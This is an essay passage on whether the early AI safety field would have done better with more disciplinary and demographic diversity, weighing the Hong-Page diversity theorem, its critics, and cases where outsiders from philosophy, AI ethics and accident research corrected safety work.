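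Hong and Page added a theorem with four assumptions: no agent ever makes things worse, no agent can always find the best point, at every other point at least one agent can find an improvement, and one agent is better on average than all the rest. Then, for some number *N*₁ and some larger number *N*, *N*₁ agents drawn at random will do better together than the best *N*₁ out of *N* agents drawn at random.

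The mathematician Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that Hong and Page's theorem is almost empty. The group and the pool it is chosen from can be far larger than the number of different agents, so the same agent appears many times. Suppose there are six different agents, and 50 are chosen by rolling a die. The chance that all six appear is better than 99.9 per cent, and by assumption all six together always find the best point. If the die is instead rolled 10,000 times and the best 50 are kept, the top agent will have come up well over a thousand times. The "best group" is then 50 copies of that agent, which by assumption sometimes fails. The theorem therefore shows only that six different agents beat one, and Thompson concludes that it does not apply to hiring people, who don't come in identical copies. She also found that the theorem is false as Hong and Page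 stated it, because it lacks a necessary condition.

Later critics disagreed about how much of Hong and Page's work holds up. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) supports Thompson's criticism and presents an opposing theorem in which ability trumps diversity. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues were less critical of the simulation. They repeated it on 1,000 random circles, and the random group won 97.6 per cent of the time. They also reported that the missing condition is easy to supply.

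Grim and colleagues' own objection is that the "best" agents are just the luckiest. When every point has an independent random value, an agent that does well on one circle is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. An expert should be able to solve new problems of a familiar kind. When the team gave neighbouring points similar values, so that skill carried over from one problem to another, groups of experts typically beat the more diverse groups.

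Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found another reason for the random groups' success. Each agent has three of the twelve possible steps, so the chance that ten random agents all lack a particular step is 0.75^10, or about 6 per cent. In nearly half of the trials, the random group had all twelve steps and could try every one. In a version of the model where skill helps, the best agents did better when groups were small and problems simple, and random groups had a slight advantage when groups were large and problems complex. They believe differences in how people think probably help groups, but that these models can't show when.

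### Does the argument apply to AI safety?

The model assumes that everyone can tell whether a step is an improvement, but alignment researchers often can't. Some of AE Studio's respondents worried that the field had no objective measures of a project's impact and no reliable way to correct itself. If a psychologist proposes a new approach and the engineers think it is worse than the old one, the group will argue instead of making progress, and the engineers will probably win because there are more of them.

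Skill also carries over from one problem to the next in much of AI safety. Somebody who has run experiments on one language model will be quicker with the next, and experts beat random groups on problems of that kind. Skill carried over less to the founding questions, such as what an advanced AI might want and what it would mean to control one. Nobody in 2009 had a record of solving them, so a test of mathematical talent may have been a poor guide to who would do it well. The diversity argument therefore applies best, if it applies at all, to those early years. But the group was very small then, and in Reijula and Kuorikoski's model ability tends to matter more than diversity in small groups.

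Hong and Page also say that their result concerns differences in how people approach problems, not differences in sex or nationality. They think it plausible that background shapes how people think, but warn that groups with varied identities often have more conflict and less trust. A man and a woman who both studied machine learning and read the Sequences at 19 may get stuck in the same places. An engineer and a labour lawyer probably won't, even if both are men. On this argument, the shortage of disciplines should have hurt the research more than the shortage of women.

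Most importantly, the agents in Hong and Page's model all start with the same goal, so the model can't show whether a different group would have chosen a better one. This matters because critics of AI safety complain largely about the field's choice of problems.

Comparisons of papers by real mixed and single-sex teams can mislead because larger teams are more likely to include both sexes and also tend to attract more citations. If women are 12 per cent of a field and teams form at random, about 21 per cent of two-person teams will be mixed, compared with about 72 per cent of ten-person teams. Mixed teams could therefore appear to do better research even if sex made no difference. A fair comparison has to match teams for size, seniority and subject, and even then the results could reflect who chose to work together. Reijula and Kuorikoski say the case for diversity over ability rests mainly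 on models, in the absence of controlled experiments.

### The group that worried early

Defenders can reply that a narrow group got the most important thing right. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about catastrophe from advanced AI when hardly anyone in computer science was, and by 2025 three-quarters of Field's experts thought that technical researchers should be concerned about it. AI ethics gained much of its momentum after deployed AI systems had begun to do visible harm, and researchers who start from documented harms will struggle to warn of one that has never happened.

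Recruiting from AI ethics would have been hard in 2009, because the field took shape as an organised discipline only from the mid-2010s. Few lawyers, sociologists or engineers were thinking about AI at the time.

This reply supports the founders' choice of subject more than their methods. Much of the early research was theory about idealised agents. By 2024, AE Studio's survey respondents were most enthusiastic about testing models and studying their inner workings, and least enthusiastic about theory, including work on corrigibility (designing an AI that lets people correct it). Popularity is a poor measure of value, and AE Studio, which favours neglected approaches, cautioned against abandoning theory. Still, the field has moved far from its founders' first work, and their early warning does not show that they were the best people to decide how to respond.

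Two or three people can notice a danger and then recruit economists, lawyers and safety engineers to work on it, so the people who heard the warning did not all need to be alike. The defence is therefore strongest for the first few recruits and gets weaker with each later one.

### Mistakes that outsiders caught

Research on lie detection provides an example of an outside discipline correcting alignment work. If researchers could tell from a language model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true, they might be able to catch it lying. One method is to train a probe, a small program that uses this activity to sort true statements from false ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recount how two philosophers, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, examined such probes. They found that a probe might be useless as a lie detector because it was picking up some other property of a sentence,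 such as whether it contains a negation.

Philosophers are trained to ask what a measurement measures, though a careful engineer could have found the same fault. Philosophy was also always closer to AI safety than sociology or law were, since Bostrom, a philosopher, helped found the field. The episode is better evidence that a second discipline helps than that the missing disciplines would have helped.

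Concerns typical of AI ethics have also exposed a fault in a safety measure. Weidinger and colleagues, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote, pointed out that some methods for stopping language models from producing toxic text had also biased the models against marginalised groups. A researcher who measured only toxicity would have judged these methods successful. Technical researchers could easily have tested for the bias once somebody had thought to look for it.

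Explainable AI is a neighbouring field that tries to show users why a system gave a particular answer. Its researchers built many techniques assuming that these explanations would help people work with AI. Experiments with real users then found that explanations can lead people to rely too much on a system and make worse decisions. *Studying People to Study AI* presents this as a warning to AI safety, where researchers often use a language model to simulate how people would react.

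AI safety was also slow to use existing research on accidents in complex systems such as nuclear power stations. The sociologist Charles Perrow published a well-known book on why they happen in 1984, and engineers have long studied how equipment, staff and management fail together. *Studying People to Study AI* dates AI safety's interest in this research to about 2022 and describes it as a response to critics. Earlier contact might have led AI safety researchers to consider the companies and operators around an AI system as well as its goals. It is hard to name a specific result that would have come sooner, because few powerful general systems were in use before about 2020, so there were few operators to study.

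Money also limited the choice of methods. One interviewee said a typical computational paper cost less than $1,000. Another had abandoned a study of how people's brains respond to working with AI because it would have cost $300,000, more than half of SIAI's annual budget in 2011.
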